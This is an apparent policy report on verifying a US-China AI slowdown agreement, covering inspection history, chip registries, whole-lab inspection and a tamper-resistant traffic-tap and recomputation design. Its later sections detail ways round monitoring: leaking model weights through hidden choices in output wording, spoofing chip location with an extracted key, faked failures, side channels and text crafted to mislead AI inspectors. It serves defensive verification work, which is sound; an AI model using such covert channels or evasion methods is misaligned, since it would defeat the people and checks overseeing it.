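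Technical work could still have helped, as an invented example shows. Suppose instruments record 70 ambiguous events a year and inspectors choose among them at random. Three inspections give a 4% chance of visiting the site of any one secret test, and seven give 10%. If better instruments reduce the ambiguous events to 14, three inspections give a 21% chance, so the Soviet number of three would offer more assurance than the American number of seven had before. Technical work can make the disagreement easier to settle in this way, though it cannot determine whether 21% is enough.

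Much of that improvement came from the Group of Scientific Experts, which governments set up at the Geneva disarmament talks in 1976. Its members designed a worldwide exchange of seismic data and tested it in large trials that began in 1984, 1991 and 1995. The last used a prototype data centre near Washington. Daley counts two decades of such work before the test-ban treaty adopted the group's concepts. Negotiators in the 1990s could start from a monitoring system that scientists from many countries had already operated together.

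The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 dealt with a narrower dispute. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, but the US government doubted that distant seismometers could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough, and the treaty remained unratified. In August and September 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. One method measured the explosion's power by how fast the shock wave crushed a cable buried near the device. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December, 16 years after its signing.

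The experiment gave both sides practice with intrusive equipment on secret sites, which no laboratory study could have done. It does not deserve all the credit, because relations were improving fast and the same leaders had already signed the INF Treaty. Better equipment also does not always bring governments closer together. Daley points out that opponents of a test ban emphasised a real evasion method, muffling an explosion inside a large underground cavity, and treated any remaining chance of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. He expects similar arguments over limits on AI training. He also warns that a more sensitive monitor may reveal more secrets, which gives the inspected state a reason to allow it less access. Joint tests of AI verification would therefore need to measure what each device leaks as well as what it detects.

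### How far the comparison holds

The fastest inspections started under threat. Syria faced air strikes, and Iraq had just lost a war in 1991 and faced another in 2002. Neither the United States nor China could use such threats to force the other to open its data centres, so four or 19 days would be a poor guess for how soon inspections would start under an agreement between them. The INF Treaty is a better guide. Andersson Sundén and colleagues' inspection data support this, because the parties to bilateral treaties nearly always inspect each other rather than use an international body. However, one treaty is weak evidence for a forecast, and the delay between its signing and first inspection mostly reflects the time needed for ratification. A US president could make a less formal agreement with China without waiting for the Senate, as long as domestic law already allowed inspectors into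 private data centres.

A permanent inspectorate can cover a great many buildings. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The number of chips is a bigger obstacle. The two INF declarations together listed 7,771 missiles, launchers and other items, while Clymer estimates that Google alone has the equivalent of millions of AI chips. Inspectors could count racks and sample the chips inside, but they could not examine every chip as INF inspectors examined missiles.

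Computation is also harder to inspect than a missile. An INF inspector could check a missile's length and diameter against the declaration, but an inspector can't tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. The INF Treaty raised one similar problem, that an SS-20 could be hidden in an SS-25's canister, and solving it required the X-ray machine and took 22 months. With a limit on training or automated research, inspectors would be unable to see directly what they needed to verify in nearly every check, and the operator would have more to keep secret than a rocket stage's dimensions.

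These cases support a fairly confident estimate of how soon inspectors could begin visiting data centres. If staff, legal rights and a list of sites are ready, visits could begin within days or a few weeks of a decision. If governments must first create an inspectorate, two to seven months is consistent with the record. There is no comparable figure for checking what chips compute, because no past inspectorate has had to do it. Votkinsk suggests that a treaty may permit inspectors to use a device long before the device works, even when the technology is already on the market.

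AI inspections could take longer to start for two further reasons. The On-Site Inspection Agency borrowed its missile specialists and linguists from the armed forces, which could order them to move, whereas many of the people who understand large AI clusters work for the companies that would be inspected. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior engineers in frontier AI earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical weapons procedures of 1997 still largely apply. A device that took as long as CargoScan to enter use might check for a training method that developers had already abandoned.

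Before the first team left, the INF inspectors also had the advantage of knowing how many missiles should be at each site, what size they were and where to find them. Neither the United States nor China has given the other a comparable list of its AI chips.

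## What inspectors can check at once, and the chip records they need

Inspectors could learn a good deal in the first weeks of an agreement without new devices. They could visit data centres and count chips while analysts at home studied satellite images, electricity use and chipmakers' sales records. These methods work much better on declared sites than on undeclared ones, so the results depend heavily on what records exist before the inspectors arrive.

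### Visits, satellite images and power data

Site visits are the simplest method. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that states could begin them immediately. Inspectors would count the chips in a data centre and install security cameras, mainly to make sure declared chips stay where they are. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper adds that inspectors could also examine chips for signs of tampering and audit the site's security.

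If the operator lists the serial number of every chip, inspectors can draw numbers at random and ask to see those chips instead of checking them all. Suppose 1% of the listed chips are missing because the operator has moved them to a secret site. A sample of 300 then has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99^300), and a sample of that size works almost as well for a list of a million chips as for a list of 50,000. However, sampling only tests the list, so it cannot detect chips that the operator never listed.

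Analysts can use satellite images to look for undeclared sites. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes what they can find in commercial images. Large data halls usually have flat, often pale roofs and stand near substations, rows of backup generators and clusters of cooling fans. A building of similar size with only lorries and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. Images taken over months also show how fast construction is progressing. In the study's two cases, a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the images did not always match what the companies had announced.

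Satellites cannot photograph chips through a roof. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that analysts would struggle to work out from satellite images how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power they use. FAS accepts that the chips can't be seen but thinks images can support broad estimates of a site's capacity. Its method is meant for sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Smaller data centres may occupy existing city buildings and have none of the usual signs.

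A careful state could still cheat. If each AI chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, a 50-megawatt site holds about 33,000 chips. A state hiding 200,000 chips would need 300 megawatts, which would be conspicuous in one place, but it could divide them among 20 sites of 15 megawatts each. Electricity records might reveal some of these sites, because few buildings draw 15 megawatts day and night, but the state could put the chips next to a smelter or chemical works that already uses that much power. Splitting up the chips would make it harder to train one large model on them, though experts disagree about how much harder.

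### Sales records, staff and intelligence

Chipmakers' sales records show how many chips left the factory and who paid for them, but they are much more reliable on the number than on the buyer. According to *The H20 Problem* by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies (the pieces of silicon inside chips) from Taiwan's TSMC. TSMC could have counted every die correctly and still recorded the wrong customer. Sales records also don't show what happens to chips after the first sale unless someone requires buyers to report it.

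Staff can explain what images and ledgers don't show, such as what a building is for or why a team stopped using the company's normal systems. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines collected from chip smugglers. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the Commerce Department would have 120 days to open a secure channel for reports and would have to investigate credible ones within 60 days. The bill then went to the House of Representatives. Such a reward might persuade a dealer in Singapore to talk, but it would be less likely to persuade an engineer on a secret state project in China, who would risk far more than a job. Inspectors could also interview staff, though loyal employees may lie.

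Intelligence agencies can intercept communications and follow customs records and large payments without the other side's permission. IFP recommends that US agencies build ways of monitoring AI computing that need no foreign cooperation. They could do this before any agreement, and the monitoring would be useful even if there never is one. Intelligence findings are harder to use in public, because showing the evidence may expose its source. If an agency were confident that China had a hidden site, it might persuade a president but not an international body.

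### Inspectors inside the companies

Inspectors can learn little from any of these methods about whether a laboratory is using its chips for forbidden research. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a commentary published in AI Frontiers on 5 August 2026, Choussat and Khoja propose a way to find out, which they call whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They would have broad physical access and could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything.

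The proposal relies on monitoring that companies already do. Choussat and Khoja say that most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes, and that companies routinely keep logs of experiments and the jobs submitted to their chips. An inspectorate would ask to read these records and could use AI agents to search them for signs of a violation. Inspectors on site would question staff and look at the hardware. To enforce a limit on automated AI research, they would start with the jobs that use the most computing power and check what each was for. They could also limit how long AI agents work without supervision, or forbid the agents to start training runs on their own.

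A government could also restrict post-training, in which developers improve a model's skills after its first large training run. Inspectors would measure how much more capable the model became, and could see from the training data which skills the developer was working on. An agreement might permit training in medicine or safety while restricting other fields.

Choussat and Khoja conclude that a slowdown needs political will but no new inventions. They think whole-lab inspection alone could support a slowdown for many years while governments develop better tools. The argument is strongest for limits on automated research. These limits are hard to check from the chips alone, but the people in charge of the work will usually have discussed its purpose. To hide a large project inside an inspected company, managers would have to keep it out of the messages, code, job logs and conversations of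 everyone involved.

The weak point is that the operator runs the systems inspectors would read. Choussat and Khoja describe how a state might fake a chip's workload to defeat a monitoring device. The same state could order a company to falsify its logs, or move a team to a building with separate computers. Choussat and Khoja rely on the breadth of the inspectors' access to make this difficult, and it probably would, but nobody has tested how difficult. A willing company could test this now by hiding a forbidden training run among its normal work and inviting experienced investigators to look for it.

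Inspections risk exposing a company's secrets, because inspectors can remember code even if read-only access prevents them from altering it. Devices meant to protect those secrets are not yet reliable against a determined state.

Choussat and Khoja reply that states can already steal most of what inspectors would see. Researchers change employers and publish their work, and companies share breakthroughs on internal messaging systems that many staff can read. A foreign government can bribe or coerce an employee, break into a network or plant spyware in equipment before delivery. They think AI development would remain enormously difficult to protect from a state even after companies closed the obvious gaps, and that if one country raced ahead, its rival would soon copy its methods.

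This reply has some merit, but theft is slower, riskier and less complete than an invitation to read everything. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the proposal, because if Chinese and American spies already knew nearly everything that happens inside each other's companies, neither government would gain much from sending inspectors. Inspectors are worth sending because they can learn what spies miss, and a company that admits them would be giving up that information. The country that is ahead would give up more.

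The reply also barely addresses state secrets. An AI company may do classified work for its government, and its messages and job logs could show what that work is. Governments could move classified projects to separate premises that inspectors may not enter, but those premises would be the ideal place to hide forbidden research. Governments would have to be far more worried about AI than they are today to let inspectors in. Choussat and Khoja expect events such as mass unemployment or an AI-assisted terrorist attack to cause that worry. They suggest that if either country refused or withdrew access, the other could slow that country's AI development with export controls, sabotage of key suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs, which would be closer to conflict than to verification.

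Even perfect access to known companies would not reveal a project elsewhere. To find such projects, Choussat and Khoja propose requiring the leading chip producers to hand over detailed production and sales records, comparing the totals with the computing power each side has declared, and using satellite images and electricity data as an extra check.

### Why inspection depends on a baseline declaration

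A baseline declaration should cover chips in storage, in transit or out of use as well as those in data centres, so that inspectors can check any chips they find against it. Suppose they find 10,000 AI chips in a warehouse outside Shenzhen or Phoenix. Without a declaration, the discovery alone doesn't prove a violation, because the owner can say that the chips were always there and are doing harmless work. If the party submitted a declaration that omits these chips, it has broken the agreement whatever they are doing.

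False declarations are easy to write. In Syria, the facilities that inspectors visited matched the government's list, but the list was incomplete. The only good protection is records that predate the declaration and that its author cannot change.

Such records are most useful if companies make them before anyone has a reason to hide chips. A manufacturer that logs serial numbers for warranty claims, or a cloud company that lists its equipment for its insurers, gains nothing by leaving some out. Once a government expects an agreement, it may want to keep a reserve of chips that the agreement doesn't cover. It can tell companies to buy through intermediaries, lose paperwork or report working equipment as broken. Earlier records still limit what the government can plausibly declare, especially if a copy is in another country.

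For some chips, that period is already over, because US export controls have given Chinese buyers a reason to conceal purchases for years. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Part of its evidence was 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated quantities implied a stock of around 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though CNAS called these figures patchy and probably unreliable.

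Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Indictments and investigative journalism account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

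The upper figure is more than five times the lower one, which suggests how poorly investigators reconstruct records afterwards. China could still declare these chips in a baseline, and the United States could encourage it to by promising not to punish the owners. The United States has already taken a small step of this kind for Chinese firms' subsidiaries abroad. FDD (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reported that new Commerce Department guidance would let firms that had bought controlled chips without a licence keep using them until further notice. A future agreement could allow this only if the owner declares the chips.

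### How a chip registry would work

A registry is a chip list that companies keep up to date so that a government can produce a baseline declaration from it when an agreement requires one. MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centres because many data centres do not train AI and very few companies can make the chips.

*Plan A* includes a registry of this kind. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that chip factories, large buyers and data centres would have to register with the government and accept inspections, and that a buyer would need permission to resell chips. The essay compares this with US controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax, and guesses that it would raise chip prices by a few per cent. The rules would not cover ordinary phones and laptops, because the plan estimates that a cheat would need 5% to 10% of the world's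 total to train one leading model.

The manufacturer starts each chip's record at the factory by giving the chip a serial number and entering its type, production date and first buyer. A number printed on the casing is easy to copy, so the chip should also contain a private key, a secret number it uses to sign messages in a way other chips cannot imitate. Inspectors at the factory would check that the number of chips recorded matches the number produced.

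When a chip changes hands, both the seller and the buyer confirm the transfer. The seller remains responsible for the chip until the buyer confirms, and so must account for any lost shipment. The seller must also find out who really controls the buyer, because otherwise a shell company could confirm the transfer and disappear. The records must also cover leases, because the company that owns a chip may not be the one using it.

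Somebody must then check that the chip is where its owner says it is, and one way to do this remotely is to time a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its private key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip could not be in China.

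An operator can add delay to a chip's reply but cannot remove the delay caused by distance, so timing can prove that a chip is close to a server but not that it is far away. Signals in real cables travel more slowly and less directly than a beam of light, so the server needs to be fairly near for the result to be useful. Even then, timing only narrows the location to a region, and an inspector still has to visit the declared building to find the chip.

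The more serious weakness is that the test locates the chip's private key, not the chip. MIRI warns that current chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting this key. The attacker could then put it in an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would answer every test on time while the chip ran in Shenzhen. Signal timing may be enough to catch commercial smugglers, but a rival state could defeat it unless the key is better protected.

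Finally, the registry has to add up. Every chip that a factory has made must be at a declared site, on its way somewhere, or out of use. Here is an invented account for a world with 20 million AI chips:

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Made, according to factory records | 20,000,000 |
| Confirmed at declared data centres | 19,100,000 |
| Confirmed in warehouses or in transit | 300,000 |
| Broken or scrapped, with proof | 400,000 |
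| Unaccounted for | 200,000 |

The missing 200,000 chips are 1% of the total. Some may have failed years ago without any record, so a gap of this size does not prove cheating. Inspectors can still use it to decide where to look, particularly if most of the missing chips went to a few buyers. A cheat could hide the gap by reporting working chips as broken. To prevent this, the registry could require owners to keep dead chips until an inspector has seen them. It should also track total computing power, since a new chip may do the work of several old ones.

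This calculation can detect purchases through shell companies as well as ordinary theft. When Huawei bought dies from TSMC under false names, an accurate production total would still have shown that the dies had been made and shipped, even if the sales ledger listed the wrong destination. The total also has to include Chinese production. Washington can order Nvidia to open its books, but it would need Beijing to open those of Huawei and its manufacturer, SMIC.

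Neither government is likely to show the other its registry before there is an agreement, but each could still prove later that its entries dated from before then. A hash function turns any file into a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single entry. A government could publish this code every month and keep the file secret. Once there was an agreement, it would hand over the file, and the other side would recompute the code and compare it with the published one. A match would show that nobody had edited the entries since the code was published, but not that the entries were accurate.

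### What US rules require so far

The United States has parts of a registry, which it designed to enforce export controls. In January 2026 the Trump administration introduced rules tied to its decision to sell certain AI chips to China. According to Astral Codex Ten, the rules require chipmakers to identify their customers, as banks do, and to show that those customers identify their own customers. Chipmakers must also certify how well their customers' customers protect the chips from theft.

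A broader bill, the Chip Security Act, was close to passing in early December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence legislation, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location of advanced AI chips sent abroad, or to monitor the stock. Eastland's sources said the text had changed little in the final negotiations.

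The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March by 42 votes to 0 allows more than one method. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reported that it would not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and would accept some of their existing security practices. The Commerce Department could choose signal timing or only periodic audits of the buyer's premises. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced. An owner who knows the date can move chips before the auditors arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors make some visits at random or at short notice. Rehman says she has no legal experience, but the passages she quotes support her reading.

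The system might arrive slowly. The department would have a year after the act becomes law to require a basic security mechanism, up from 180 days in the first draft in 2025. In the same year, it would have to write a rule requiring companies to report any chip whose mechanism cannot confirm that the chip has stayed out of forbidden countries, including cases of suspected tampering. For more advanced mechanisms, the department could take two years to study the options and up to two more to require them. If the president signed the act in December 2026, basic checks could start as late as December 2027 and advanced ones as late as December 2030, though the department could move faster.

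Industry has become less sceptical about whether tracking is possible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, but had put nothing in writing. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report processors' locations for US government audits. Eastland reported the change just after senators had questioned Nvidia's chief executive about the company's compliance with export controls.

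The most useful part of the act for an international agreement may be an optional provision that would allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and user of every advanced chip exported. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. It would be a good start on a baseline for American chips in other countries, but it would not include chips that stay in the United States, which China would most want to know about, or chips that China makes for itself.

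Existing records also don't fully show who owns the chips. FDD found it unclear how many chips Chinese firms had obtained through subsidiaries outside China. Many of those subsidiaries are in Southeast Asia, and orders from that region had surged over the previous year. If a company in Beijing were using a subsidiary's chip in Malaysia, a location check would correctly place the chip in Malaysia but would not show who was using it.

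### How many chips a state could hide

The most specific estimate comes from AI Futures Project, whose researchers considered a Chinese effort to divert chips that begins one year before a deal. In a passage that a reader quoted in an online discussion of *Plan A*, they estimate with 80% confidence that the effort could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power by the start of the deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that both governments are competent and that the United States carries out the plan's policies.

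The estimate comes from modelling, and nobody can check it against a real case. The group has said that its members had different intuitions about secret projects while writing and remain substantially uncertain. Much of the optimism comes from how concentrated the chips are. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say that large, declarable data centres hold about 99% of AI computing power. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group would trace most of the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The estimate therefore depends partly on having the kind of records that a registry would provide.

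If the world had 20 million equally powerful chips, the interval would run from 20,000 to 280,000 chips, and a 1% gap would be 200,000. At the chip speed used in the first section, 200,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 15 days, or one ten times larger in about five months. They would first have to be working, have enough power, and be linked well enough to train one model.

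The danger from hidden chips depends on what the agreement allows everyone else to do. *Plan A* lets declared computing power keep growing and puts tighter limits on improvements in algorithms, partly so that a secret project falls further behind. In one branch of the scenario, a hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million. Under an agreement that froze the number of chips, hidden chips would not fall behind in this way, and they would become more useful each year if their owners found better algorithms while the declared side stood still. A freeze therefore requires more accurate chip records than *Plan A* does.

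The one-year start is another important assumption. A state that began earlier would have more time to buy chips in small lots, and Chinese buyers have in effect already begun, even if they only meant to evade export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be 3.3% of a world total of 20 million, more than twice the top of the AI Futures interval. If the total grew to 200 million and every new chip were registered, the same 660,000 would be 0.33%. If new chips kept leaving the factory without records, the hidden share could stay the same or grow.

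## Choosing and testing the monitoring devices

A verifier can use a reliable chip registry to learn how many chips a party has and roughly where they are, but not what the chips are computing. Several kinds of device could help to show that, and the right choice depends on what the operator claims. For example, the operator might claim that the chips in one data hall are used only for inference with an approved model, which means running the finished model to answer requests.

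The operator could break this rule by serving a different model, by training a new one, or by using the approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as designing its successor. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya considers the last the hardest to catch. A system that could detect it should also detect the other two.

Cankaya expects that summary figures, such as the total computing used for training or the split between training and serving, would reveal little about whether an operator was keeping rules like this one. The verifier therefore needs evidence about individual pieces of work: the request, the answer and the model that produced it. However, requests may contain customers' secrets, and rerunning them requires the model's weights. The operator will not show either to a rival, so the verifier has to check this material without seeing it.

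### Recording everything and checking a sample

Cankaya's design records all the traffic in a form that reveals nothing, then checks a small random sample in a sealed room inside the operator's data centre. For a hall that serves a model, it works like this:

1. The operator puts a group of servers, perhaps with a few hundred chips, behind a boundary that only a few cables cross. Guards, sensors and inspections make sure that nothing else carries data in or out.
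2. On each cable, an optical splitter sends a copy of the traffic to the verifier's recording device, while the original signal continues on its way.
3. The device computes a hash of each batch of traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. This is the same kind of short code that could prove when a government compiled its chip registry. It does not reveal the traffic, and the operator cannot in practice find other data that would produce the same code.
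4. The operator stores the traffic itself, with notes on what each part contains.
5. Days or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends them into the sealed room through a one-way link.
6. The operator supplies the matching traffic, the model's weights and the settings it used. Computers in the room check that the traffic produces the recorded hashes.
7. The computers run the request through the approved model again and compare the answer with the recorded one. Software also looks for signs of forbidden use.
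8. Only a verdict leaves the room.

Suppose the operator secretly served an unapproved model, and three weeks later the verifier happens to pick one of that model's answers to check. If the operator refuses to supply the traffic, it fails the check. If it supplies an invented answer, the hash will not match. If it supplies the real answer, the approved model will not reproduce it.

Secret training would face a similar problem, because the new model would have to leave the hall to be useful elsewhere, and that traffic would not match any approved request. If the operator used the new model inside the hall, its answers would not match the recomputed ones. The chips could still do secret work, but the taps make it hard to get the results out.

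The recording device has to block hidden signals as well as copy traffic. The sender of a network message can choose some of the numbers in its header, so an operator could hide information in them, or in the timing and order of messages. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway on the cable that prevents this by overwriting these numbers and releasing messages on a fixed schedule. Each side's device commits to a random number before it sees the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can choose the replacement numbers.

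Engineers still have to agree on what to hash. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* lists options ranging from every transmitted bit to reconstructed content without its headers. If the hash covers the headers, the operator can reproduce it later only if it has stored them too, which companies do not usually do. Cankaya and colleagues hash only the content.

### Why the two sides need not trust the same chip

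Nobody knows how to prove that a chip contains no hidden sabotage, which is the obstacle to the simpler idea of using a monitoring chip that both governments trust. Researchers have altered a chip's behaviour by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuitry, and such a change is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

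In this design, the only parts that both sides must trust contain no chips. An optical splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light passes from one to the other. Inspectors can examine splitters under a microscope or take one to a laboratory. A one-way link has a laser at one end and no light source at the other.

Every processor belongs to one side, and the other side monitors its output. For example, the operator does not trust the verifier's recording device, so a splitter on the outgoing cable gives the operator a copy of every hash the device sends. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic. If the device sent part of the model's weights in place of a hash, the operator would see the difference.

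The device's light might still carry a hidden message in its timing or colour. To remove any such message, the operator passes the hashes through its own equipment, which converts the light to an electrical signal and back, then sends it on at times the operator chooses. The verifier does not trust that equipment, so another splitter returns a copy of the output to the verifier's device, which checks that the hashes have not changed.

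The sealed room follows the same principle. Cankaya recommends putting at least three computers in it, one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party, each with different chips and software. Nothing leaves the room unless all three agree. The computers can use ordinary AI chips for the heavy calculations because a sabotaged chip cannot fake a match by repeating the expected answer. A small trusted computer gives the AI chip the request but withholds the answer that the operator recorded.

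A verifier's computer could still leak a little information by deliberately disagreeing, because each disagreement would give the verifier one bit (a single yes or no). The parties would need to agree how many disagreements to tolerate before they investigate.

The design relies on walls, guards and inspections instead of trust in chips. Governments have more experience with those measures, but they must maintain them at every monitored site for as long as the agreement lasts.

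### How many checks are enough

The arithmetic is the same as for sampling a chip list. If a share p of the recorded work breaks the rule, the chance that n random checks all miss it is (1 − p)^n, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. After 300 random checks that find no violation, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the work breaks the rule.

The size of the fleet again makes no difference to the percentage, but a small share of a huge fleet is still a lot of work. Cankaya uses the example of 200,000 chips that answer about 17 billion requests a day:

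| Random checks in a day, all clean | Share that could still break the rule (95% confidence) | Requests that could still break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 500 million |
| 300 | 1% | 170 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 17 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 5 million |

The number of checks the verifier needs depends on the rule. At the chip speed used in the first section, 1% of those 200,000 chips would take about four years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, so 300 checks a day could be enough for a limit on training. That would probably be too few for a limit on automated research, because a developer could do a great deal of forbidden research with 170 million requests a day to a capable model.

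Long-running violations are much easier to catch than those that last only a few hours. If an operator breaks the rule in 0.1% of its work, 300 checks a day have a 26% chance of finding a case on any given day, but a 95% chance of finding at least one over ten days. An operator that wants to stay in the agreement must avoid being caught even once.

The 3/n rule holds only if the samples are random, meaning the operator cannot predict or influence which hashes the verifier picks. All the work must be on record. If a party has hidden 5% of its chips, 300 clean checks on the other 95% show only that at most about 6% of its total work is in violation. Each check must also detect any violation in the work it examines. If checks detect only 30% of violations, 300 checks are equivalent to 90, and the bound rises from 1% to 3.3%.

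Working out what an answer was for is much harder than identifying which model produced it, which is fairly mechanical. Cankaya suggests that AI inspectors could read the samples inside the sealed room, but lists their resistance to deliberate deception as an open question. A request might contain text written to mislead the AI inspector, and a forbidden project might consist of thousands of requests that each look harmless. Inspectors who can read a company's messages and job logs would have a better chance of recognizing the requests' combined purpose.

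False alarms could be as damaging as missed violations. If one check in 10,000 fails because of a software bug or a faulty chip, a verifier that makes 10,000 checks a day will average one false alarm a day. A cheat could then pass off a real violation as another malfunction. If the verifier treated every malfunction as cheating, the agreement would soon collapse. Cankaya wants tests to identify the usual causes of false alarms, and a procedure, agreed before deployment, for telling errors from violations.

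### Ways round the taps

The biggest known gap is that an operator can hide secret messages in the model's own answers. AI chips round numbers as they calculate, and doing the calculations in a slightly different order can change the rounding and occasionally the wording of an answer. If the verifier tolerates such differences, the operator can encode a message by choosing among the acceptable wordings.

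Cankaya and colleagues estimate that current checking methods leave room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token (a word or part of a word). With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the hall runs at full capacity and the operator controls every answer. If hidden information were limited to 0.01% of output, as Clymer wanted, the same leak would take about four and a half months.

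Exact recomputation would close the gap. Cankaya argues it is possible if the operator records the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together at each step. The computers in the sealed room could then reproduce every rounding error. Cankaya has demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, which is far smaller than the leading models, using software not yet optimized for speed. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had already released software that makes a large model's output exactly repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed, which suggests the method could work on bigger systems.

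An operator could also fake hardware failures and encode a message in the point where each answer breaks off. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would leak only about 1,000 bits a day from the same fleet. Other signals might bypass the cables and leave the hall as radio waves, sound or fluctuations on the power line. Cankaya thinks engineers could use jammers and filters to hold these channels below a few kilobits a second, but not eliminate them.

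At one kilobit a second, leaking a one-terabyte model would take more than 250 years, but the result of an experiment might need only a few bytes. The gateway does not limit what an operator hides in incoming requests, so the operator could send secret instructions into the hall, have the chips run forbidden experiments and signal back which ones worked. To rule this out, the verifier must also account for how the chips spend their time or what they hold in memory.

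### Why training is harder to check than serving

Serving a model consists of short, separate jobs, and a computer that has the model's weights can repeat any one of them. In training, each step starts from the weights produced by the step before. To check a step in the middle of a run, the computers in the sealed room would need a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved earlier in the run) and all the data used since, and they would have to repeat every step from the checkpoint to the one being checked. The original run may have used tens of thousands of chips, whereas Cankaya imagines a sealed room with as few as three racks.

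Training a model produces far more network traffic than serving one. In his study of network taps, Cankaya calculated that 256 chips serving a large model would generate about 385,000 tokens a second. Even with 250 bytes of overhead per token, that is less than one gigabit a second, which ordinary equipment can hash in full. Chips training a model together exchange updates so fast that taps between them could probably record only random samples.

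The verifier could avoid tapping this traffic by drawing the boundary around the whole training cluster, but an entire run could then take place inside it. Taps between smaller groups of chips may not help either, because the groups are growing. Google's can include more than 9,000 chips, and Cankaya warns that a leading developer's whole training run could finish inside one without any data crossing a tap. Optical splitters do not work on the copper cables inside many Nvidia racks. Developing copper taps would require help from the companies that make the switches or signal boosters, and would take at least a year before manufacturing could start.

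For a ban on training, the verifier only needs to confirm that all the declared work was serving models. Recomputation would also help against the reinforcement learning strategy that worried Clymer, in which an operator generates attempts on declared chips and updates the model on hidden chips. After the first update, the model would no longer match the approved one, so its later attempts would fail recomputation.

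An agreement that permits some training is harder to verify. Until better methods exist, it could require developers to register hashes of their checkpoints and training data, and require independent experts to test each finished model before it is approved for use. The tests would show what the model can do, but might miss abilities the developer had deliberately hidden.

### How the other devices compare

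Boundary taps with recomputation can answer the most detailed questions, but other devices are simpler or cover some of their gaps.

| Device | What it could show | Does it fit existing chips? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary taps with recomputation | Which model produced an answer, and possibly what for | Yes | Parts exist; the design aims for installation in weeks or months |
| Taps between servers | Whether chips are working together on undeclared training | Mostly on optical cables | Optical version needs tests; copper version needs at least a year before manufacturing |
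| Traffic limits | That chips cannot easily train a large model together | Yes | Experiments and an early prototype |
| Power and activity sensors | Whether work looks like training or serving | Yes | Early demonstration |
| Memory checks | That chips have no room for an undeclared model or data | Yes, but normal work must stop for a full wipe | Early tests |
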